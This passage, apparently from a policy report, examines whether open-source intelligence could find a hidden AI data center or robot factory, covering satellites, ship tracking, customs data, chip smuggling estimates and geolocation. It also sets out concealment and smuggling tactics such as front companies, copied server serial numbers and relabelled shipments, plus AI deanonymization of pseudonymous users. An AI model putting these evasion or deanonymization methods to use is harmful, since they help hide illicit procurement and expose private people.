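A mine hides the building altogether. Engineers can reach the chips to repair them, which they cannot easily do at sea, and the digging looks like mining. Using an existing mine might also avoid some of the delay that Hendrycks and colleagues expect for a data center deep underground. But the heat still has to leave the mine. Carrying away 150 MW with water that warms by 5°C would take a flow of about seven cubic metres per second, as much as a small river. Large fans or cooling towers at the surface could remove the heat instead, but a mine with much more cooling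 than its neighbours would look unusual.

Scher and Thiergart note that governments already use geophysical methods, such as listening for vibrations, to detect underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten think these methods are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country, because the sensors have to be close to the site, and vibration damping might defeat them. The methods would also be of little use to a trailing actor that relies on open sources and cannot put sensors in the leader's territory.

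A facility on the seabed would be hard to detect by its heat. Teague and colleagues imagine 75 to 100 sealed pods, each drawing about 2 MW, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. They calculate that in a current of only 0.17 metres per second, 200 MW of waste heat would warm the surface by no more than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. The heat would be easier to detect in a calm lake, where 150 MW could warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when the warm top layer does not mix with the water below. Detecting the pods by sound would probably require a sensor within 5 to 20 km, in most cases inside the leader's territorial waters.

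Installing the pods is much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. Monitors can follow these ships and watch the shipyards that might build the pods.

Repairs are the other difficulty. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Teague and colleagues therefore expect either regular visits by repair ships, which satellites could see, or a lot of spare equipment.

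Their analysis is about training a new AI system, but a leader that already has the best one may mainly want to run it. A chip failure during training may stop the whole run, whereas a failure among thousands of separate copies of a finished model need only stop the copies on that machine. In Microsoft's two-year underwater experiment off Orkney, fewer than 1% of the 864 servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Those servers had no AI chips and together drew only 240 kilowatts, so the result may not carry over. If it does, a seabed site would suit covert conversion better than secret training.

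### Many small sites

The leader could also split its data center into 20 sites of 5,000 H100-equivalents. At Scher and Thiergart's ratio, each site would draw about 6 MW, below Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW limit.

Splitting a facility into 20 sites also gives the searcher 20 chances to find one. If a search has a 10% chance of finding each site, and the chances are independent, it will find at least one site 88% of the time. If the chance per site is 1%, this falls to 18%. Splitting up therefore helps the leader only if it makes each site much harder to find. The chances would probably not be independent, because the sites are likely to share a design and a builder. A disguise that works at one site may then work at all 20, but a searcher who sees through it at one site learns what to look for at the others.

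Even then, finding one site would expose only 5% of the computing capacity. Owning a 6 MW data center is unremarkable, and nothing about the site would indicate that there were 19 more.

Spreading a training run over many sites makes it slower and more difficult, because the sites must constantly exchange data. Training across sites is becoming more practical, however, and Baker and colleagues count this among the things that make hidden data centers harder to find. It also moves traffic that would otherwise stay inside one building onto lines between sites, where an intelligence agency might be able to recognize it but open-source analysts cannot intercept it. Separate copies of a finished model need to exchange much less data, so dispersal, like the seabed, is more attractive to a leader that wants to use its AI than to one that still has to train it.

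### Seeing it built and seeing it run

A large data center under construction changes visibly for many months. The Federation of American Scientists' study follows one in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, a 100 MW project by the company Khazna. A satellite image from May 2024 showed construction yards five months before Khazna announced the project. By mid-October, a free image with pixels ten metres wide showed the outline of the site. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed that the foundations were unfinished.

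Pictures from this stage can reveal details that a roof later covers. The study suggests that the foundation layout may show how many rows of computer racks the owner plans to install. A searcher who finds the site after completion could look for this in archived images, if a satellite took a sharp one at the right time.

Once the building is finished, ordinary images show little apart from parked cars, and heat becomes the better evidence. In *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data center building with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling units across the roof were all cold, so the building was not yet running. Scher and Thiergart write that a working data center may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run constantly. That could help distinguish it from a factory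 that shuts down at night, though not from a smelter.

A drone has to fly near the building, and a leader can prevent that. Satellites are harder to keep away, and the commercial thermal satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, takes images with 3.5-metre pixels. According to the Federation of American Scientists' study, useful traces of data centers should be visible at that resolution, but the study leaves testing this to future research.

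Installing chips in an old factory avoids most construction. The building's outline predates the project, so change-detection software could detect only a new substation or extra cooling. If the leader can hide those too, searchers may never get a good opportunity to find the facility. A seabed facility, by contrast, is conspicuous during installation but nearly invisible once it is operating.

### Could 100,000 chips stay hidden?

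Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a hidden site of anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, are more optimistic about finding sites above 10,000, citing the sites' large footprints, substations and distinctive heat.

Koopmanschap and Barten disagree with Scher and colleagues less than it seems. They also think that sites of 10,000 are mostly detectable when nobody disguises them. Scher and colleagues' plan combines satellites with mandatory reporting, inspections, whistleblowers and state intelligence, most of which a trailing actor would not have without a treaty. They still disagree about how much a disguise helps. There is almost no evidence about that, and Koopmanschap and Barten themselves call active concealment under-investigated.

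One estimate suggests that a secret project could be much larger than the one in the running case. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China limit AI development. Readers discussing its *Additional research for Plan A* quote its estimate that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the deal. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 15 times the capacity in the running case. This is how much China could obtain, without accounting for the chance that someone later finds the sites. The group stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

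A leader that expects sabotage if caught wants to know that it will probably stay hidden, which is a stronger claim than that secrecy "cannot be ruled out." It probably could not hide a single undisguised 150 MW site, at least in a country that trailing actors are already watching. Building next to a smelter would improve its chances, but nobody has measured by how much.

### The power plant and the robot factory

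The power plant may expose the leader before the data center does. A leader that generates its own electricity leaves no trace in a utility's records, but it needs turbines or some other large power source, and these have distinctive shapes. Gas turbines, for instance, stand in neat rows with round exhaust stacks.

The gas turbines that partly power xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis have been counted from aerial and satellite images. The permits available to xAI in 2024 covered 15 temporary turbines. In spring 2025, photographs from a plane hired to survey the site showed 35, which the Federation of American Scientists calls a clear violation. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. It received approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

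People with no access to the site thus learned more from its power supply than the company had declared. But they had advantages that people searching for a hidden buildout would lack. Colossus's location was publicly known, its neighbours were already interested in it, and a plane could legally fly over it. Analysts can also count turbines in satellite images, as the October image shows, but only after someone has decided where to point the satellite.

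Comparing what an owner declares with what the turbines imply could still work on a disguised site. A leader that hides its data center has to say that the building is something else, and every kind of business has a plausible range of power use. If a supposed car-parts plant has turbines or a substation for 150 MW, an analyst can tell that something is wrong without seeing any chips. At Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists' study roughly estimated the capacity of a new substation by comparing its size with that of another one. The result, about 150 MW, matched the local utility's plans. An analyst could do the same at the car-parts plant. The method fails if the leader chooses a cover business that uses that much power.

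Nobody has published an estimate of the smallest robot factory that a satellite search can find. The features that identify data centers would be of little help, since a factory need not have rows of backup generators or oversized cooling. A search for data centers that treats lorries and loading areas as signs of a warehouse would classify the robot factory as one and discard it. A larger factory would be easier to notice, but not necessarily easier to distinguish from a car plant.

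Robot production can also be split up more easily than a training run. One plant can make motors, another batteries and a third circuit boards, all of which have other customers, and only final assembly produces something recognizable as a robot. Satellite images might then show several growing businesses and no robot factory. The movement of parts from one site to the next would connect them.

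## Ship tracking, trade records and the accounting of AI chips

Goods that move between sites or countries usually leave a record. Ships broadcast their positions, customs offices list what crosses the border, and chip makers report their sales to shareholders. These records might connect several ordinary-looking factories to a single project.

### Ships that broadcast and ships that don't

International rules require every passenger ship and every other ship above 300 gross tons to carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), according to *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026). The transponder broadcasts the ship's identity, position, speed and course at intervals of two seconds to three minutes. Companies collect these signals by satellite and sell them, so a trailing actor can buy a record of where most large cargo ships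 have been.

A captain can switch off a ship's transponder, but the ship will still show up on satellite radar because its metal hull reflects radar strongly and looks like a bright spot on a dark sea. A searcher can work out where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite passed and pair it with a bright spot. In the simplest method, described in *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023), a program chooses the pairs that make the total distance between ships and spots as small as possible. Any spot left over is a ship that wasn't broadcasting, often called a dark ship.

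*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, Nature, 2024) applied a more careful version to coastal waters around the world. It covers 2017 to 2021, so its figures are not current. A simple program flagged pixels much brighter than the sea around them, and a neural network then checked each one and estimated the object's length. To match ships to these objects, the researchers calculated where each type of ship was likely to be some minutes before or after a broadcast. They scored every possible pair by this probability, by how closely the ship's length matched the estimate, and by how likely radar was to detect a ship of that size.

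The researchers tested the detector on ships that were broadcasting, because they knew those ships were there. It detected more than 95% of ships longer than 50 metres and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres. They estimate that at most about 2% of detections were false.

They found that public tracking data omitted 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21% to 30% of the activity of other vessels, mostly transport and energy ships. Many of these ships weren't hiding. Some boats don't have to carry a transponder, and most of the missing transport and energy ships were in parts of Asia where satellites receive the signals poorly. The missing share also varies a lot from place to place. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, estimated that about 35% of longline fishing was missing north of Madagascar, but only 10%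 near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

Coverage has improved since then. Global Fishing Watch, the organization behind both studies, added optical images in July 2025. According to its *Message from the CEO*, this nearly tripled the number of vessels it can detect, and sharper images from Planet now show boats only five metres long. Other researchers are trying to improve how satellite images are analysed. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) estimates a ship's size from radar so that it can be checked against the broadcast record. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) describes a satellite that processes images on board to look for changes in ship positions, without waiting for computers on the ground.

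Most of this progress concerns small boats. The cargo ships that might supply a hidden buildout are far longer than 50 metres, and radar already found nearly all ships above that length in 2021. Timing is a bigger problem, because the two radar satellites in the Nature study together passed over a given place only about every six days, and a ship could arrive, unload and leave between passes. Radar also can't show what the ship was carrying.

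*Charting the Uncharted* (Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning to estimate how much crude oil was shipped on tankers that had switched off their transponders. It puts the amount at 9.3 million tonnes a month from 2017 to 2023, nearly half of all seaborne crude exports. An earlier version of the paper estimated 7.8 million tonnes a month, or 43%. Outsiders therefore know roughly how large this trade is, but the oil still reaches its buyers.

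### Catching a false position

A ship can also leave its transponder on and broadcast a false position. Raymaker and colleagues searched for false positions in the broadcasts of more than 367,000 ships over about ten weeks in the winter of 2024–25. Their program flagged a ship if its reported position was more than 5 km from the one predicted from its speed and heading, if it seemed to be on land, or if it seemed to be travelling faster than 60 knots, which is well above the usual container ship design speed of 19 to 25 knots. To avoid counting brief glitches, the program recorded an episode only when at least 70% of the positions in half an hour were implausible.

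This produced 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships. The researchers then looked for places where many ships had episodes together and found 31. At least 22 of these showed strong evidence that someone was transmitting false GPS signals. One was in the Red Sea, where the pattern appeared as early as January 2025, months before false signals led the container ship MSC Antonia to run aground there. The method raises few false alarms. At 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with any reported interference, it typically flagged fewer than 0.1% of ships and never more than 1%.

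These results cover interference that affects every ship in an area. A leader would more likely falsify the track of one ship, and Raymaker and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases. In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) likewise keep only events that several ships share, and they warn that broadcasts alone cannot establish who is responsible. A false track that followed a normal route at a believable speed would pass all the physical checks.

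Satellite radar is a better check on a carefully forged position broadcast. It would show no ship at the broadcast position and an unexplained ship somewhere else. But a satellite has to image at least one of the two places at the right time, and an analyst has to be interested in that ship.

### Measuring a port from orbit

Satellites can give some indication of how busy a port is, even if the government publishes no trade figures and ships don't broadcast their positions. In *Watching Trade from Space*, Jung (2026) compared successive radar images of the same port to measure how much had moved, then added data on night lights and 90 facts about the port, such as its depth and its cranes. Jung trained a machine-learning model on American ports to relate these data to trade, and tested it only on ports left out of the training data.

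The model ranked ports fairly well by the amount of cargo they handle. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.71 on American ports and 0.58 on 113 European ones. It could not predict the tonnage of European ports, partly because American and European statistics count different things. At American ports it did better on arriving cargo (0.78) than on departing cargo (0.48), probably because imports sit in the yard longer. Better accuracy on arrivals is useful in a search for a hidden buildout, since a project under construction takes in far more than it sends out.

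Jung then applied the method to Russia. The radar measure of activity at Baltic and Black Sea ports had moved together with the record based on ship broadcasts for years, but after the sanctions of February 2022 it more than doubled relative to that record. The comparison shows roughly where ships had stopped broadcasting. A trailing actor could use it to notice that a port near a suspected site had become unusually busy, but not to learn whether the cargo included turbines.

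### Customs records and front companies

To find out what a shipment contains, an analyst needs paperwork such as customs records, which typically list the sender, receiver, type of goods, weight and declared value. Data firms sell records of individual shipments for some countries, but other countries publish only totals.

Two governments normally record the same trade, one as an export and the other as an import. If the leader stops publishing its figures, its partners' figures still cover the same goods. When both publish, an analyst can compare them. For example, if the leader reports importing $200 million of large transformers in a year, while its partners report exporting $500 million of them to it, the missing $300 million might be a hidden purchase. The gap could also have an ordinary explanation, such as goods that left in December and arrived in January, or that stopped in a third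 country on the way.

Smugglers use third countries too, and trade totals sometimes reveal it. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites customs data showing that shipments of American chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and came under sanctions. Imports from American chip firms also rose steeply in Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan.

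Another approach is to compare a country's purchases with what it could plausibly use. Singapore accounted for 18% of the 2024 revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. But only 300 AI companies started in all of Southeast Asia between 2013 and 2024, compared with 394 in Germany. Grunewald and Fist conclude that a reasonable share of the chips was meant for China. The figures do suggest that, but a company can also have ordinary reasons to send its invoices to Singapore and its goods elsewhere.

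The buyer named in a customs record may be a front company. Grunewald and Fist write that a smuggler can set one up online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. Software can speed up the investigation by comparing names (including different spellings of the same foreign name), addresses, phone numbers, directors and founding dates, then mapping the companies that share them. A shared director alone means little, but two companies that registered in the same week, use the same phone number and both import servers deserve a closer look.

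Software can also learn what is normal for each product, including its price per kilogram, route and means of transport, and flag shipments that differ. Chinese chip sellers have told reporters that they relabel their shipments as tea or toys. If a smuggler declares false contents and a false value that match, the software has to rely on details that are harder to fake. For instance, it might flag cheap tea sent by air.

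It is hard to measure how well such programs find front companies, because nobody has a complete list of them to test against. The low base rate is also a problem. Suppose a country has a million importers, of which 20 are fronts for the leader. A program with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10,000 innocent companies. If analysts already know one of the fronts and check only the 200 companies with links to it, they should expect about two false alarms. Company records are therefore much more useful for investigating companies linked to a known front than for finding the first front.

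### Weighing the shipment

The leader in the running case needs 100,000 H100s. These usually come in eight-chip servers that weigh about 130 kg each, so it needs 12,500 servers, weighing about 1,600 tonnes in total. A large cargo plane can carry 100 to 130 tonnes, so all the data center's chips would fit on 13 to 16 flights, or little more than one a month for a year.

Ship tracking wouldn't detect these flights. Planes broadcast their positions too, but a dozen extra cargo flights wouldn't stand out at a busy airport. Sending the servers by sea would hardly be riskier, since they would fill about 80 containers on ships that carry thousands. Newer chips would make the shipment smaller. Epoch AI estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips have about as much computing power as 250,000 H100s, so the leader would need only 40,000 of them to match 100,000 H100s, and they would fit on about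 half a dozen flights.

The rest of the buildout is much heavier, as these rough estimates show:

| Item | Weight | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 eight-chip servers | 1,600 tonnes in total | A dozen or so cargo flights |
| A main transformer for a 150 MW site | 100 to 200 tonnes in one piece | Heavy-lift ship or barge, then a special road or rail vehicle |
| A large gas turbine | Often over 100 tonnes | Much the same |
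| Steel frame for a factory of 100,000 square metres | About 5,000 tonnes | Ships, trains or some 200 lorries |

Electrical transformers are the most promising item on this list for a searcher. They are shipped in one piece, few ports and roads can handle the largest ones, and few businesses need them. Steel weighs more but is much less informative, because every builder buys it. The leader can avoid the heaviest turbines by using many small ones that travel on lorry trailers.

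A large industrial country can make its own steel, and perhaps its own transformers and turbines, and what the leader buys at home doesn't appear in foreign trade records. Chips are easier to transport unseen but harder to obtain without foreign suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. An outsider is unlikely to be able to track the chips in transit, but can estimate how many leave the factory.

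### Chip smuggling to China as a test

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The smuggling that followed is the best available test of whether public evidence can expose hidden procurement, because the chips are valuable, the smugglers have good reasons to hide, and journalists, prosecutors and researchers have all been investigating.

Reporters noticed AI chip smuggling early, finding smugglers moving tens of chips at a time in 2023. By the summer of 2024, The Wall Street Journal had counted more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and The New York Times had found a similar number. In December 2024, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites with an automated tool, checked the results by hand, and found 132 listings for banned chips or servers. The advertised stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, although some of the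 listings were probably fake.

It was much harder to find out how many chips were smuggled. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. By June 2025, their median estimate for 2024 was 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. It uses two methods, one based on chips that left legal supply chains and the other on chips on sale in China.

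For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up the known cases and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of this. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and accounts for about 111,000. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, so Epoch AI discounts them. In Megaspeed's case, it allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips were smuggled.

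Epoch AI then had to guess what share of all smuggling has become known. Its median guess is 25%, chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives 10% to 60%. This guess affects the total more than any other part of the calculation. Without any discounts, the 282,000 documented H100-equivalents would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80% of smuggling is known, and 2.8 million if 10% is. With its discounts, Epoch AI gets a median of 530,000.

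For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for chips that buyers import without using a seller. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

The two medians are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence for both includes some of the same chips, and the second method largely follows Grunewald and Fist's earlier model. Averaging the two estimates also narrows the final range, which makes sense only to the extent that their errors are independent. Even so, about two years after newspapers established that chips were being smuggled on a large scale, the top of that range is still more than five times the bottom.

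The evidence also comes late. The servers that the Supermicro indictment explicitly traces to China got there in April and May 2025, but prosecutors published the charges only in 2026. At the doubling time that Davidson and Hadshar guess for robots, a factory could nearly double its output during that delay.

### Where the chips went

Public evidence has been weakest on where the chips ended up. Reporters learned that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often sent servers to Hong Kong and then across the border to Shenzhen. The reporters rarely found the buildings where the chips now run.

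Smugglers can hide where chips end up, as in a case that The Information reported and Grunewald and Fist retell. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a local front company with its own website and email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data center so that the chips would be in the right place if Nvidia sent inspectors. The order was large enough to trigger an inspection. Some weeks after the chips arrived, they left for China.

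During those weeks, an inspector would have found every chip at the location listed in the paperwork. Repeated inspections would help, but inspectors identify servers by serial number, and a smuggler could copy the numbers of the removed servers onto other machines. Anyone who saw both servers with the same number would have strong evidence of fraud, but inspectors can't enter the building where the smuggled one is kept.

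AI contributed little to this. Apart from the automated search for listings, the evidence came mainly from court documents, interviews, company records and reporters who contacted sellers. Smuggling to China is thus a better test of public evidence in general than of AI-assisted OSINT. Better language models might have read more listings and connected more front companies, but they could not have supplied Nvidia's count of the servers at Megaspeed's sites. Grunewald and Fist note that researchers could trace chip smuggling to Russia because Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian military hardware; nobody collects such samples in China.

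If Epoch AI's median estimate is right and all the documented cases are real, nearly 380,000 H100-equivalents reached China without anyone reporting a specific case. That is almost four times the 100,000 that the leader's data center would need. But these chips probably went to many different buyers, and a hundred small orders are easier to overlook than one large one. Of the documented cases, only Supermicro and Megaspeed are as large as the leader's purchase would be. Epoch AI also points out that catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals.

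On the other hand, many smugglers are visible only because they need customers. Selling banned chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise. A leader that buys for its own use doesn't need to, and Epoch AI acknowledges that journalists are much less likely to learn about such purchases. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers. A covert state project would probably belong to the other 18%, about which there is almost no evidence.

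### How far the chip count reaches

A leader that is allowed to buy chips doesn't need to smuggle them, so the useful evidence is the accounting of who owns the world's AI chips, which starts from sales instead of shipments. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could not assign 4.5 million chips to a particular company. Of these, 1.12 million belong to unspecified Chinese owners, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

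Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1.12 million "chips" is probably in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in documented smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. This implies that China's legal purchases and domestic production total a little under 1.2 million H100-equivalents, close to Koopmanschap and Barten's figure.

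Epoch AI assigns 15.7 million chips to owners by dividing up the total statistically, not by following each chip to a customer. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Financial analysts have estimated each customer's share, for example about 21% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta. Epoch AI compares these shares with what the companies report spending on equipment and buildings, adjusts them slightly, and assigns the chips in proportion.

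Epoch AI has better data for some owners. The cloud company CoreWeave publishes its power capacity and has published chip counts for some years. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate that CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. A cross-check using the ratio of computing capacity to power at another company's site gives 734,000, which is 6% less.

An error of 6% could be larger than the leader's secret data center. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's 550,000 H100-equivalents were around 3% of all the AI computing capacity Nvidia had sold since 2022, so one percentage point is roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. If the analysts put Microsoft's share at 21% and it was really 22%, they would miss nearly twice the capacity the leader needs.

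Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also tracks only who owns chips, not where they are or how they are used, and it counts chips that an AI developer rents as the cloud company's. As of late 2025, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. If the leader is one of them, it can put 100,000 chips in a secret building without changing the count. Each of the four largest owners has four to seven times as much Nvidia capacity as xAI, so the secret site would hold only about 3% to 5% of such an owner's Nvidia capacity.

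Estimates of use might narrow this gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes a newer project that estimates how much computing capacity five leading AI developers use for research, training and running their models. If a company owned far more capacity than it used and rented out, it would need to explain the difference. But the difference would have to be larger than the errors in both estimates, and a difference of 100,000 H100-equivalents probably wouldn't be.

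The ownership count sets a limit on large projects outside the big companies. A state that wanted five million H100-equivalents in secret would need more than all the capacity Epoch AI has not assigned to a particular company, so it would have to take some from owners whose holdings analysts watch closely. A project using 100,000 could fit within the unassigned capacity, so the count would not help rule it out.

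Outsiders could not make a comparable count for the robot factory. They can estimate AI chip ownership because one company sells most of the chips and has to report its revenue to shareholders. Robot parts come from many suppliers, which rarely publish who bought what. Trade records might show that a country had begun to import far more precision motors than its known factories need, but not if the leader buys from domestic suppliers.

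## What language models can learn from online traces

Purchases from domestic suppliers don't appear in foreign trade records, but a large construction project also produces paperwork at home, and its workers post online. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how three people at the company, which tracks American energy projects, spent most of a summer using such traces to identify planned data centers. They went through hundreds of state permits, because almost every data center has backup diesel generators and the owner often needs a permit to run them. In Texas they found 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate project under the name Longhorn Data Center. Investor filings often gave a site's exact power capacity, and local news stories led them to zoning applications.

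Some owners use shell companies to hide their identity, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC, but a shell company needs the same permits as anyone else. A government that builds in secret can exempt itself from permit requirements. Many of Cleanview's finds also came from developers' websites, where they advertise for tenants.

Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes a similar search in Chinese. Strider, an intelligence company, looked for facilities that Chinese sources call intelligent computing or supercomputing centers and found 207. An analyst at a Chinese government-affiliated institute had counted more than 250, finished or under construction, by mid-2024. If the two counts use similar definitions, Strider missed at least a sixth of the centers, even though it was looking only for ones that somebody had announced.

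The main kinds of trace differ in what an analyst can learn from them:

| Trace | What it can show | What it usually can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Building or environmental permit | Location, size, generators, water use | The real owner, if a shell company applied |
| Tender or contract | The equipment and its specifications | Where the buyer installed it |
| Job advertisement | The skills an employer wants, and in which town | What the new staff will work on |
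| Staff profile | Who moved, when, and from which employer | What they do now |
| Worker's photograph or video | What a site looks like from the ground | The exact place, unless the background reveals it |
| Local complaint | That building work is going on, and since when | What the building is for |
| Paper or patent | What a group of researchers can do | Anything the group keeps secret |

Job advertisements may be the most useful of these traces for detecting the robot factory in the running case. The factory looks like a car-parts plant from above, but a car-parts plant has little reason to hire specialists in robot hands. To avoid detection, a leader could advertise through a recruitment agency in another city or not advertise at all.

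### The reactor near Leshan

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, including Jeffrey Lewis, suspected that China was building a reactor at a mountain site near Leshan, in Sichuan, to make plutonium or tritium for nuclear weapons. Satellite images from 2020 to 2023 showed homes being demolished and water intakes being built, work that would fit many kinds of reactor.

According to Associated Press' *Satellite images and documents indicate China working on nuclear propulsion* (2024), the documents instead led researchers to conclude that the reactor was a land-based prototype for an aircraft carrier. Contracts for steam generators and turbine pumps implied a pressurized water reactor of a kind suited to ships. The institute responsible for developing China's aircraft carriers had bought reactor equipment "intended for installation on a large surface warship". The researchers also used personnel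 files, a resident's complaint about noise and dust, and an environmental impact report that outsiders could read even though it classed the project as secret.

The documents were less useful for pinpointing the location. Jamie Withorne of the Oslo Nuclear Project, who reviewed the findings, thought the project was likely at this base, which has six other reactors, but only possibly in the building the researchers had picked out. The researchers already suspected the site before they read the documents. The case therefore shows that documents can reveal what a known site is for, which satellite images rarely do, but it doesn't show that documents would have led anyone there.

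Language models would make it practical to repeat this work at thousands of sites. They can read tenders, scanned permits and complaints in many languages and pick out the few that an analyst should see. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, reports that even GPT4all, an early open model that runs on an organization's own computers, scored 0.90 at sorting documents, where 1 means that it found every relevant document and flagged no irrelevant ones. It also reports that language models systematically failed to extract names and technical details from text about cyberattacks. Newer models probably do better, but this is a serious weakness here because a name or a part number is often the only thing that connects a tender to a building.

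### Locating a photograph

Photographs and videos can show who uses a building. Satellite images show similar permanent military buildings at several places on the Chinese side of the border near Ladakh, but not who uses them. *What Satellite Images Don't Tell Us* (Ayoush 2026, published by India's Takshashila Institution) describes Chinese television footage of regular army troops at one of these places. Analysts located the footage by matching its ridges, roads and buildings to satellite images, and so learned that regular troops, not only border guards, were using buildings of this type. Ayoush warns that similar buildings elsewhere may serve other units or purposes.

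General language models can now do part of this matching. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, chosen to exclude famous landmarks and anything else that directly identified the place. The model first listed clues such as terrain, vegetation and buildings, then narrowed the location from a broad region to a pair of coordinates. Broad features of the scene mostly helped identify the region, while small local details helped identify the exact place. Google's Gemini-3-Flash placed 26% of the photographs within 1 km of the correct location and 58% within 25 km, at about 17 cents per photograph.

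Even an answer 25 km off could save a searcher a lot of work. A circle with that radius covers about 2,000 square kilometres. In the imaginary country of nine million tiles, the satellite detector would raise about two false alarms inside the circle, compared with 9,000 in the whole country. But about four in ten photographs would come from outside the circle.

Models have scored higher on other, easier tests. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* (Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues) used 100 private photographs that had never been online, so no model could have memorized them. The best models named the right city or a more precise place for 66% of the photographs, and the best score for naming the country was 95%. Most were taken in Europe, and some showed landmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly placed a photograph of a Sicilian harbour in Lebanon when the researchers worded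 the request one way, and on Crete when they worded it another. An analyst who tried both wordings would at least have noticed that the answers disagreed.

Asking the model to explain its answer is a less reliable check. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with champions of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a street scene is. The best model named the right country 91% of the time, and the world champion did so 97% of the time. But the models' explanations often cited details that weren't in the picture. Some small open models' explanations were hardly better than those of a model given the answer but not the image. A trailing actor that can only run small models on its own computers should therefore expect much worse results than the best model's.

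Accuracy also depends on the region. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models with web search and found scores up to 42.7% higher in some areas than in others. Newer models are not always better, either. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* found in August 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 was considerably worse at geolocation than the earlier o4-mini-high.

Pictures of a hidden buildout would probably be harder to locate than those in these tests. A worker's photograph of an assembly line or a row of servers has no hills or shopfronts to help identify the place. Photographs taken outside during construction are the most likely to help, but Shi and colleagues found that editing a few local details cut the share of photographs located within 1 km from 26% to 4%.

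### Linking an account to a person

Engineers who would never name their employer may still complain about it under a pseudonym. Investigators have always been able to identify some of these people, but it took hours per person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) measures how well AI does this.

Researchers tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, web links and other direct identifiers, they gave the agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong person in 25, and gave no answer in 86. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

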